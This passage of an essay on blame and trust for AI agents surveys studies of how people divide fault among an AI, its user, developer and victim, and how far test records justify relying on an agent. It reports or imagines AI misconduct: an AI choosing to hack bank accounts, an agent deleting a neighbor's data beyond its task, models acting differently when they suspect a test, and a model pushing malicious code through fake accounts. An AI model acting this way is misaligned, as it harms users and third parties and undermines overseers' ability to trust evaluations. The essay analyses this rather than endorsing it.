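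Participants thought the act about equally wrong whatever type of agent Jarvis was. Blame depended far more on whether he knew about the pollution than on the type of agent, and when he knew, average blame was above the midpoint of the scale even for the robot. Participants were told in the story that the robot "knew", so it isn't surprising that they agreed. But they could also have given higher ratings to weaker descriptions, such as that it merely "had information", and they showed no greater preference for these when Jarvis was a robot than when he was human.

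Oddly, people blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain washed it away. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. The difference was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, and then only barely, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, agents that learn from complaints could receive less criticism for a gamble that hurt someone than for one that turned out well.

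### The bypassing hypothesis

Research on human beings offers another explanation of why determinism might seem to be an excuse, which is that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports that in some of the earliest studies, typically 65 to 85 percent of participants judged that people whose acts were determined were free and responsible. Knobe's *Free Will and the Scientific Vision* describes a study in which participants read about a man in a deterministic universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, and 72 percent said he was fully responsible. But Knobe's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025) reports that most people say no when asked in the abstract whether anyone in such a universe can be responsible.

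Murray and Nahmias (2012) argue in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* that many people who deny that a determined agent is responsible have misunderstood determinism. They take it to mean that an agent's thoughts make no difference to what she does, a mistake known as bypassing. Suppose a woman brakes because she sees a child in the road. Even if everything is determined, she might well not have braked if she hadn't seen him, so seeing him made a difference. If her thoughts were bypassed, she would have braked whatever she saw. Many participants in these studies agree that in a deterministic universe, what a person wants has no effect on what she does. If that is why they deny responsibility, their answers don't support incompatibilism.

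Rose and Nichols think people reason in the opposite order, first deciding that nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible, and then concluding that thoughts make no difference there. In their study of 60 people, this order fit the answers better than the reverse. The sample is small, but Murray and Nahmias's own data turned out to fit both orders. One of the statements used to measure bypassing, that people in a deterministic universe have "no control over what they do", is also ambiguous, because an incompatibilist could agree with it without misunderstanding determinism.

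The hypothesis does not fit machines well. Rose and Nichols describe a study in which Joshua Knobe asked participants about computers in a deterministic universe. They tended to disagree that the computers' programs and data have no effect on what the computers do. Knobe concludes that people think a computer could work normally in such a universe but that human action would break down. People think a person there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it.

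So someone who excuses the taxi for being deterministic probably understands that its software controls the brakes, but may believe that a deterministic program has no thoughts to bypass. In Björnsson and Shepherd's third study, determinism also made people less willing to explain the machines' behavior by beliefs and desires. Participants may have thought that the machines' beliefs made no difference, or that the machines had no beliefs. Researchers could find out which by asking whether a machine has beliefs, and then whether it would act differently if its beliefs were different.

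Even young children don't seem to think that a robot's program leaves it only one possible action. Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, in *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, showed 32 children aged five to seven a video of either a boy or a robot that always played a science game. Most children expected both the boy and the robot to switch games if the science game was broken. If playing it would hurt someone's feelings, they expected the boy to switch but were divided about the robot. The children seem to have doubted the robot's response to moral reasons more than its ability to depart from its program.

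A more basic problem is that people often read indeterminism into stories meant to be deterministic, as Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) found in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*. This weakens the evidence that people are compatibilists. In a reply to Knobe's 2025 essay, Sam Murray argues that most people may have no concept of determinism. In one of his studies, a fair number of participants agreed both that a person would perform an act no matter what and that he had a slight chance of choosing otherwise. Knobe thinks such people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do.

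### The experiment nobody seems to have run

All the experiments on machines described so far date from before 2025, when few people were used to AI agents that carry out long tasks. Björnsson and Shepherd's humanoids belonged to "a world distinct from ours". People who have seen a chatbot answer the same question in two ways may now react differently to the word "deterministic".

Newer studies suggest that people see a fair amount of mind in current systems. Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 529 people, who rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants and animals but below that of adults, and its capacity for experience very low. Their ratings did not depend on whether a news story described the system in human or computational terms. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compared 14 AI systems with 12 other entities, and people rated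 the AI systems higher for moral agency than for mental agency. Some people may therefore hold an AI system to moral standards without thinking it has much of a mind.

No study seems to vary determinism and predictability independently for the same agent. Among recent experiments on blame, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varies how much agency an AI system has, and Nguyen and colleagues vary whether mock jurors can assign fault to the AI. Franklin, Awad and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unpredictable robots elicit responsibility attributions* that people hold robots responsible when neither the user nor the programmer could have predicted their actions.

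Such a study could give all participants the same story about a taxi that hits a pedestrian, but with one of four endings. In the two deterministic versions, engineers replay the taxi's exact inputs 1,000 times, and it fails to brake every time. In the two indeterministic versions, a quantum device affects its choices, and it fails to brake in 990 of the 1,000 replays. In one version of each pair, tests before the ride had revealed the fault, and in the other, no available test could have. Participants would rate the taxi's free will, responsibility and blame. The researchers would need about 1,800 participants to detect an effect as small as the one in Björnsson and Shepherd's study, where unpredictability raised responsibility ratings by 0.24 points.

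They should also run all four versions with a human driver, replacing the quantum device with chance events in the driver's brain. If determinism lowered blame for the taxi but not for the driver, incompatibilism would be a poor explanation of why people excuse the taxi. People would be treating determinism as an excuse only for machines, perhaps because it reminds them that the taxi is a machine.

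## How people divide blame among machine, user, developer and victim

Experiments on determinism mostly ask people about a machine by itself. After a real accident, people also think about whoever gave the machine its task, the company that built it, and sometimes the person it hurt. Two studies from 2026 examine how people divide the blame.

### An AI that hacks a bank

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report five online experiments with British and American participants, all using versions of one story. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a powerful AI to "generate money quickly". The AI weighs several options, decides that hacking into bank accounts is best, and causes millions of dollars in losses.

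In the first experiment, 50 people rated Henry and the AI on scales from 0 to 100. Average blame was 78 for the AI and 45 for Henry. Participants also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and was better placed to foresee them (68 against 38). Of their written explanations, 26 percent mentioned intention or foresight, 20 percent autonomy, and 18 percent that someone had broken a norm.

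The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. When Henry told it to break into accounts at the bank, average blame was 87 for him and 47 for the AI, although the AI still did all the hacking. When he asked only for money and the AI chose the method, the AI again got more blame than he did (74 for the AI and 50 for Henry). In the last version, Henry only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that wealth would increase its own influence. Here the AI chose the goal as well as the method, but the ratings hardly changed (73 for the AI and 49 for Henry).

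Henry's score of 49 is odd, because in that version he asked for nothing illegal and may not have asked for anything at all. Participants seem to give a fair amount of blame to anyone involved in the story, so the differences between versions are more informative than the scores themselves.

A third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. These are the average blame ratings, with the matching versions from the second experiment:

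| What happened | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry ordered the hacking and the AI did it | 87 | 47 |
| The AI ordered the hacking and Henry did it | 87 | 57 |
| Henry asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asked for money and Henry chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

When Henry and the AI both intended the theft, participants blamed Henry more, whichever of them gave the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that an AI carrying out an order seems to have little freedom to refuse, while a man can easily ignore a chatbot. Henry also received about twice as much blame as the AI for the same vague request for money.

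One proposed explanation is that an AI that follows orders may look like a mechanism that predictably carries out its user's decision, so people blame the user. If the AI picks the method, the connection between the user's request and the theft seems weaker. But an AI that picks its own method can be just as deterministic as one that follows orders. If this explanation is right, participants were responding to who made the decision, as many compatibilists think they should. The experiments did not measure perceived control directly, so the explanation is still a guess.

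### Adding a developer

The fourth experiment, again with about 160 people, also described what the developer had done. In the version where Henry ordered the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could find banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. In the version where Henry only asked for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

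| | Henry ordered the hacking | Henry only asked for money |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for Henry | 88 | 36 |
| Blame for the AI | 49 | 68 |
| Blame for the developer | 78 | 82 |

Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results was better able to foresee the losses than the one who had skipped the tests (81 versus 62). Yet they blamed the two about equally. They apparently did not excuse the second developer for its ignorance, which fits the view that a developer has a duty to find out how its product can fail. The comparison is confounded, though, because Henry's conduct also differed between the versions.

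The developer's presence reduced Henry's blame from 50 to 36 when he had only asked for money, but it did not significantly change the AI's. Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when an AI chooses its own methods. That conclusion goes too far because the developer did something wrong in both versions, so even a philosopher who believes in responsibility gaps could blame the developer. To test whether people see a gap, researchers would need a scenario in which the developer ran every reasonable test and still missed the danger.

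The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that works out the steps and an "agentic tool" that carries them out. When Henry had only asked for money, average blame was 79 for the tool, 70 for the language model and 28 for Henry. His blame had been 50 when the story described the AI as a single system, even though he did the same thing in both versions. If this result holds up, a user's lawyer could help her client by describing the AI to the jury as separate parts.

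This result may not hold up, because Carro and Lagnado compared people from separate experiments instead of randomly assigning them to the two descriptions. Participants in the last experiment were also about eight years older, on average, than those in the second. The claim that adding a developer reduced Henry's blame has the same problem.

### Mock jurors and a defendant nobody can sue

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the share of fault that jurors would give an AI system if it were a legal person. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four stories, all of which involved a loss of $100,000:

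- *Fake kidnapping.* A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with an AI tool, and shares them online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- *Weight-loss plan.* A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan that a friend gave him, along with the friend's own advice to fast. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
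- *Leaked manuscript.* An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The author loses his book deal.
- *Data loss.* A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. To free up space, it deletes records belonging to a neighbor's electronics store, which uses the same server.

The jurors first learned a simplified version of the test for negligence, covering care, causation and foreseeability. They then worked through three phases:

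1. They divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer, which had also developed it.
2. They learned that the AI could not bear fault and divided it again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each side would pay.

In the first phase, 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. They did so in 37 percent of verdicts about the lost data and 40 percent about the manuscript, but in only 16 percent about the kidnapping and 10 percent about the diet. One juror treated the AI almost like a careless employee, giving it 65 percent of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 percent but came close to blaming the company, adding that the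 AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this.

Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were only slightly more likely to blame the AI. Blame had a correlation of about 0.1 with believing those systems had abilities such as planning, and about the same with believing they had feelings such as pain.

### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues use the term blame leakage for cases in which some of the AI's share ends up with the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Three jurors who gave identical answers about the manuscript in the first phase show the possibilities:

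| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One juror's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Another's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| The last one's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The juror who answered 10, 55 and 35 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, so there was no leakage. The answer of 12, 47 and 41 scales the three parties' original shares up to 100 in proportion. It counts as leakage under the absolute method, because the deployer took only 7 of the AI's 15 points. It does not count under the proportional method, which requires the victim or the user to end up with more than simple scaling would give them. The answer of 25, 30 and 45 counts as leakage under both methods.

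The absolute method found leakage in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault, or 73 percent. The leakage went only to the user in 31 verdicts, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. The proportional method found leakage in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 percent. It can't handle the other two, in which the AI had all the fault and there were no other shares to scale.

Leakage can be expensive for a victim. If the court reduces the author's compensation by his share of the fault, raising that share from 10 to 25 percent costs him $15,000. If each defendant also owes only its own share and the editor has no money, the author collects only $30,000 from the deployer, instead of the $55,000 he would have collected if the deployer had absorbed the AI's fault.

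The lower figure, 27 percent, is better evidence of a problem. The absolute method assumes that the deployer should take on the blame for everything the AI did wrong, a position that Nguyen and colleagues discuss without fully committing to it. That assumption fits poorly with the kidnapping and diet stories, which they designed so that the deployer had no causal role. By their figures, these stories account for about 25 of the 97 verdicts. A juror who first blamed the AI for the kidney damage and then moved the AI's share of the blame to the friend may have been correcting a mistake. Even the 27 percent may partly reflect jurors who reconsidered for other reasons. Every juror heard that the AI couldn't bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their verdicts anyway.

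### Jurors who learn what their verdict costs

Some American compensation rules have a sharp threshold. Under contributory negligence, a victim with even 1 percent of the fault gets nothing, while some states set the cutoff at 50 percent. Under joint and several liability, a defendant with even 1 percent of the fault can owe the full amount, though some states require 51 percent. A juror who dislikes the outcome might therefore adjust the percentages to change it. In the study's last phase, a third of the jurors were to learn only gradual rules, under which each percentage point changes the payment by the same amount, and the others were to learn one rule with a threshold.

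Few jurors moved their verdict across a threshold. Jurors who had learned about a threshold did so in 10 of 258 verdicts, and nine of those ten changes helped the victim. Jurors who hadn't learned about one did so in 3 of 131. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself, but together they made a verdict on the victim's side of the threshold about 4 percentage points more likely, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

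None of the jurors who explained their change acknowledged the rule or the money. One lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for him to keep his compensation, and called it a "small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent, assuming the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though the story never said so.

This is only moderately reassuring about real juries. The mock jurors did not know whether the user could pay, so they had little reason to hold the deployer responsible for the whole sum. They also never saw an injured person in a courtroom or deliberated with eleven other jurors.

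### Older studies of cars and robots

Research on shared driving found a similar shift of blame toward humans. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) asked people about cars with two drivers, one steering and one ready to step in, each of whom could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made the mistake that killed a pedestrian, people blamed a human (87 out of 100) and a machine (84) about equally. If a human steered toward the pedestrian and the machine failed to intervene, the human got 78 and the machine 53. With the roles reversed, the human still got more blame, 73 against 57. When both drivers were machines, each got about 68, so machines were blamed less when they shared the car with a human. Ratings of the drivers' competence did not explain this.

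Awad and colleagues compare these results with the reaction to a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016. Neither the Autopilot system nor the driver braked for a white trailer against a bright sky. Rumors then spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter movie, but investigators found no evidence of this.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organization for ethnographers, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, even if that person had very little control. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* explains that supervising a car is hard because people's minds wander when they have nothing to do, and after an unexpected failure they may not have time to work out what is going on.

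The results change when a human or a machine drives alone, rather than sharing the driving. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) ran two studies, with 198 and 317 people, using stories in which a human driver or an automated car made the same mistake. People blamed the automated car more overall. They blamed both kinds of driver less in difficult situations, which suggests they make allowances for machines too. They thought the automated car was more likely to make a mistake, so expecting it to drive better doesn't explain the extra blame. Those who trusted automated cars more also blamed them more, so people may hold machines to a higher standard.

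What a machine is called slightly affects how much people blame it. In Dawtry and Callan (2023), *Hazardous machinery*, 145 people read about accidents such as a worker impaled by a metal rod on a production line. They blamed an "autonomous robot" 0.29 points more on a seven-point scale than a "machine" that did the same thing. A second experiment found a gap of 0.35, although people ascribed almost no feelings to either. The label did not affect how much they blamed the manager responsible for safety. In a story about a military robot that killed a girl, describing the robot as more sophisticated raised the blame it received from about 3.0 to 3.5, while blame for its commanding officer stayed at 5.0.

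People also judge who is to blame separately from who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues summarize a 2023 study by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and others, in which participants held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused but expected developers to pay more.

### Why the results conflict

According to Lima and colleagues, most research finds that people blame AI systems more than simpler machines, such as vending machines, but less than humans. Two exceptions are the automated cars that got more blame than human drivers and the AI that decided to rob a bank.

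Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who made the harmful decision and whether anyone else did something wrong. Henry's request for money was harmless, so only the AI broke a norm, and it got most of the blame. In the shared cars, the human and the machine both failed, so people could blame the human. People may also apply different norms to machines. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2015 study in which robots got more blame than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several.

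Being the last to act has a less consistent effect on blame. In Henry's AI, the tool that did the hacking got more blame than the language model that directed it, at least when Henry had not ordered the theft. Earlier research found the same pattern when one human instructs another. But when Henry ordered the theft and the AI carried it out, the AI got less blame than Henry. People seem to blame the last to act more mainly when those involved are of the same kind (both human or both AI), or when the last to act also made the decision.

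The studies also measure different things. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of the car with ratings of its manufacturer, so their "machine" rating partly measured blame for a company. Carro and Lagnado let participants give everyone 100, while Nguyen and colleagues made the shares add up to 100. This difference matters to a group of scientists' concern, reported in Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, that blaming robots could shield the companies behind them. With separate ratings, people can blame a robot more without blaming its manager any less, as they did in Dawtry and Callan's experiments. With percentages, every point given to the robot has to come from somebody else. Only compensation has to be divided this way, so blaming a robot is more likely to shield a company in court than in people's minds.

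All of these studies record what people say about short stories, so they don't show what people would do after a real accident. Most of the participants were paid volunteers from online platforms in the United States or Britain. The stories also told participants things that are hard to establish in real cases. For example, participants read that Henry's AI "took the initiative", but a jury would have to work out from logs and expert testimony whether that was a fair description. Awad and colleagues point out that some participants may have used "blame" only to name a cause.

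### What weight should these judgments have?

In ethics, people's judgments are useful evidence when they respond to something that matters morally. Whether a developer skipped its tests matters, and so does whether Henry ordered a theft or only asked for money. But Henry's blame shouldn't depend on whether the story describes the AI as one system or two. Researchers could sort these effects by showing the same people both versions of a story and asking whether the difference is a good reason to blame someone less. Where participants take back their own answers, philosophers can ignore the effect. Even an effect that participants stood by wouldn't show that an AI deserves blame, because they know no more than anyone else about whether such a system understands what it does.

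The law can't easily ignore these judgments, because jurors make them in real trials. Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when a human also made a mistake, leaving the companies with little pressure to improve. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when people blamed crash injuries on bad driving. Manufacturers improved their designs only after new laws required it. Franklin and colleagues worry instead that harsh reactions will slow down a useful technology. Both could be right about different crashes, so telling jurors to be stricter or more lenient with machines in general would make some verdicts worse.

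The case for ignoring public opinion is stronger when people want to punish the machine. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) uses a survey of 3,315 US residents to examine this desire and how it conflicts with existing law. Punishing a robot might not satisfy the victim, but the desire to punish it is still a good reason to make the responsible company easy to identify.

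Legislators could deal directly with leakage, which is a narrower problem. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. A victim could then collect everything owed from the company even if jurors had moved the AI's share to a penniless user. This wouldn't help in the 23 verdicts where jurors moved the share only to the victim.

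Another solution is to let jurors assign fault to the AI and have the court add it to the deployer's share. American courts already do this with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, a jury found an employee 19 percent at fault and his employer 45 percent. The court added the two, and the total of 64 percent passed the state's threshold for making the employer liable for the full amount. In the manuscript case, the deployer's 40 percent and the AI's 15 percent would total 55 percent, and no juror would have to decide where the AI's share belongs. The rule would need an exception for users like the Henry who ordered the hacking, because the AI's share there reflects his decision more than the company's.

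## Trusting an agent whose acts cannot be predicted

Jurors divide blame after harm has happened, but someone who hails a driverless taxi or gives an AI agent access to her email has to decide beforehand whether to depend on it. Even its developer can't tell her exactly what it will do.

A person can depend on an AI agent by relying on it or by trusting it. Reliance means expecting that something will work, or that someone will behave in a certain way. Trust, in the sense that interests philosophers, means expecting someone to honor a commitment, which makes betrayal possible.

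### Disappointment and betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Trust, on her first approximation, is reliance on another person's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Similarly, after someone poisons the food in a local shop, customers may have to keep buying there. They can rely on the new security guards, or on the owner's concern for his profits, without trusting anybody.

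Trust also involves discretion. Baier describes it as letting someone look after something you care about, with some freedom to decide how. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has been untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kind her intentions. Many failures of AI agents are similar. In the data-loss story that mock jurors judged, an agent that was supposed to speed up a website deleted a neighbor's records to make room. Baier thinks normal people can pick up the cues that show where their task ends. An agent that misses those cues is hard to rely on even if it is only trying to help.

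The European Commission's expert group on AI proposed in 2019 that AI technology itself should be trustworthy, as well as the people behind it. The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, rejects this. He compares three accounts of trust, which differ over why the trusted party will do what someone expects of it:

| Account | Why the trusted party will do it | Ryan's verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
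| Rational | The motive doesn't matter, only the prediction | AI qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Good will toward the person who trusts | AI feels nothing, so it has no good will |
| Normative | A commitment to what it ought to do | AI can't be responsible for breaking a commitment |

Ryan dismisses the rational account with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behavior and rely on it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

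The normative account requires the trusted party to be "an appropriate subject of blame", so an agent that deserves no blame can't be trusted. Ryan's conclusion therefore depends on whether an agent can recognize moral reasons and act on them, which is unsettled. He was also writing about narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and set more general systems aside as speculative. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found signs inside the network that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. If that is right, Mythos 5 is a better candidate for blame than Ryan's examples, but users also have a reason not to rely on it.

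Ryan discusses a case from Herman Tavani that brings back the no-choice argument. Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light when his wife urgently needs to get to a hospital. He says it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming meant that it could not freely have done anything else. A compatibilist needs a different reason. She could say that the robot never committed itself to getting his wife there, or that it could not see why an emergency matters.

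*Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics, objects that people ordinarily say they trust cars. For example, a woman might trust her well-maintained car and distrust her neighbor's wreck. If only something capable of betrayal can be trusted, then she and nearly everyone else are mistaken about their own attitudes, and a theory that implies this must explain why. Ryan could answer that people also say they trust ladders, and that this is a loose way of talking about reliance.

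The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a better reply, which doesn't require an AI system to have good will. As *Beyond the algorithm* explains, they think being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from what its designers intended, and others from a history of success. A program that warns of sepsis ought to detect sepsis because its makers built it to, and perhaps also because it has done this well enough that hospitals have kept using it.

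Simion and Kelp's kind of trustworthiness gives the program a standard it can fail to meet, which prediction alone does not. But a heart also ought to pump blood, and people don't feel betrayed by their heart when it fails. This kind of trustworthiness therefore leaves out the part of trust that connects it with blame. Ryan's practical worry is that calling the machine trustworthy lets the company disown its responsibility. He thinks eBay's customers rely on its website but trust the company, or the people who work there.

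### Does trust need predictability?

Trust involves more than prediction, so an agent can be unpredictable and still be trusted. Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that trust is "redundant when action or outcomes are guaranteed". Parents can't list everything a babysitter will do in an evening, and they hire her partly because they can't list everything that might come up. But they do need to be confident that she will stay within certain limits, such as not leaving the child alone.

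Reliance works in a similar way. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can build a business on roulette because it knows that the ball lands in each of the wheel's 37 pockets about equally often. A winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so the casino keeps on average 1/37, or 2.7 percent, of the money bet on single numbers.

To rely sensibly on an unpredictable agent, a user needs to know the range of things it might do and how often the bad ones happen. Engineers can sometimes restrict that range directly. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, so users don't need test results to rule that out. But a self-driving taxi has to drive near people, so engineers can't remove its ability to hit them, and its passengers need evidence about its failure rate.

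### 271 million miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its own analysis of its crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023.

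On a five-mile ride, the chance of such a crash would be about 1 in 300,000 with Waymo and 1 in 53,000 with a human driver. No one can predict which ride will end in a crash, but that is no reason for a passenger to prefer the human driver.

The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Waymo reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93, and 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections instead of 404. For front-to-rear collisions the improvement is much smaller, 88 instead of 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these numbers measure how dangerous it is to have the cars on the road, which isn't quite the same as how often their software makes a mistake.

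A company that reports on its own safety has an interest in the result. Waymo uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes data so that other researchers can check its figures. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

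The human injury rate is the less certain figure in the comparison because many drivers never report their crashes. Waymo estimates that police don't hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, and adjusts the human rate upward to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be smaller but still about 74 percent.

The evidence is thinner for the worst outcomes. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance matters more, and the cars' long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1 to nearly 9, which is still far below 58. The figures also cover only surface streets, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the figures are poor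 evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a snowy mountain pass.

### What a clean test record supports

Few agents have anything like Waymo's record. A developer may have only a set of tests that its agent passed. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate and *n* the number of tests. If the tests are independent of each other, the chance that the agent passes all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 tests, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the agent failed more often than that, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore say that 3,000 passes support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. This doesn't mean that there is a 95 percent chance that the rate is so low, which would also depend on what anyone had reason to believe before the tests. A handy shortcut for the limit is 3/*n*:

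| Varied tests without a failure | Highest rate the tests leave plausible | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure and then sells a million uses of the agent can't rule out 1,000 failures, though the agent may fail far less often or never.

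The calculation also assumes that the tests are varied and representative of real use. Determinism makes it easy to violate this assumption without noticing. If engineers run the taxi through one scene 3,000 times, with the same seed and the same arithmetic, they get the same result every time and learn no more than from one run. If they run 30 scenes 100 times each, they have 3,000 runs but only 30 tests, which leaves a failure rate of nearly 1 in 10 plausible. Changing the seed would show them how often the taxi fails in those 30 scenes, but they would learn little about how it behaves in other scenes.

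A city has to test every human driver separately, but tests of one driverless taxi count for every other taxi with the same software and equipment. However, identical copies also fail together. Suppose a company has one agent check invoices for fraud and a second agent check them again, and each misses 1 fraudulent invoice in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same one only once in a million. If the second agent is an exact copy that gets the same input and seed, it misses every invoice that the first one missed, so together they still miss 1 in 1,000.

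### When tests stop being a guide

*Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust in a technology naïve if it rests only on past performance, because such trust assumes that the future will resemble the past. An unchanged agent can fail much more often when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 10,000 English forms and 1 in 50 Portuguese forms. If 1 percent of the test forms are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, it fails on about 3 forms in 10,000. In a market where 30 percent are in Portuguese, it fails on about 61 in 10,000, or about twenty times as often.

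Attackers can deliberately change which webpages an agent encounters. A failure that occurs on one in 1,000 random webpages may seem tolerable, but someone who finds a page that causes it can publish a thousand copies. If the agent always reacts to that page in the same way, it will fail on every copy.

A different problem arises when a system can detect that it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and made the engine run cleaner during them. More tests of the same kind would only have produced more clean results. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

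Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when someone was testing it, and that it had told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict, according to Pogorelec (2026) in Help Net Security.

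Tests can understate how often a model will misbehave in real use if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves 1 time in 100 when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 90 percent of tests but only 5 percent of real tasks, it will misbehave in 1 in 1,000 tests and nearly 1 in 100 real tasks. Running more of the same tests would give the developer a more precise estimate of the rate in tests, but not of the higher rate in real tasks.

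It is uncertain how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to score transcripts of its behavior tests. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

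A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but the attack by Mythos 5 suggests that believing nothing is real can also make a model behave worse. Developers therefore can't assume that the true failure rate is somewhat higher than the measured one.

Reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect its awareness of being tested, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put that awareness into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

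Records of real use avoid much of this difficulty, since the tests were meant to imitate real tasks. But some of the failures in those records will have hurt someone. A cautious developer would start with tasks where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, and extend the agent's permissions as its record grows.

### After a failure

If an agent passes 2,999 varied tests and then fails one, its highest plausible failure rate rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The developer would need roughly 1,750 further tests without a failure to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. The failure changes very little for someone who was relying on the agent to fail less than once in 500 uses, because the highest plausible rate is still below that limit.

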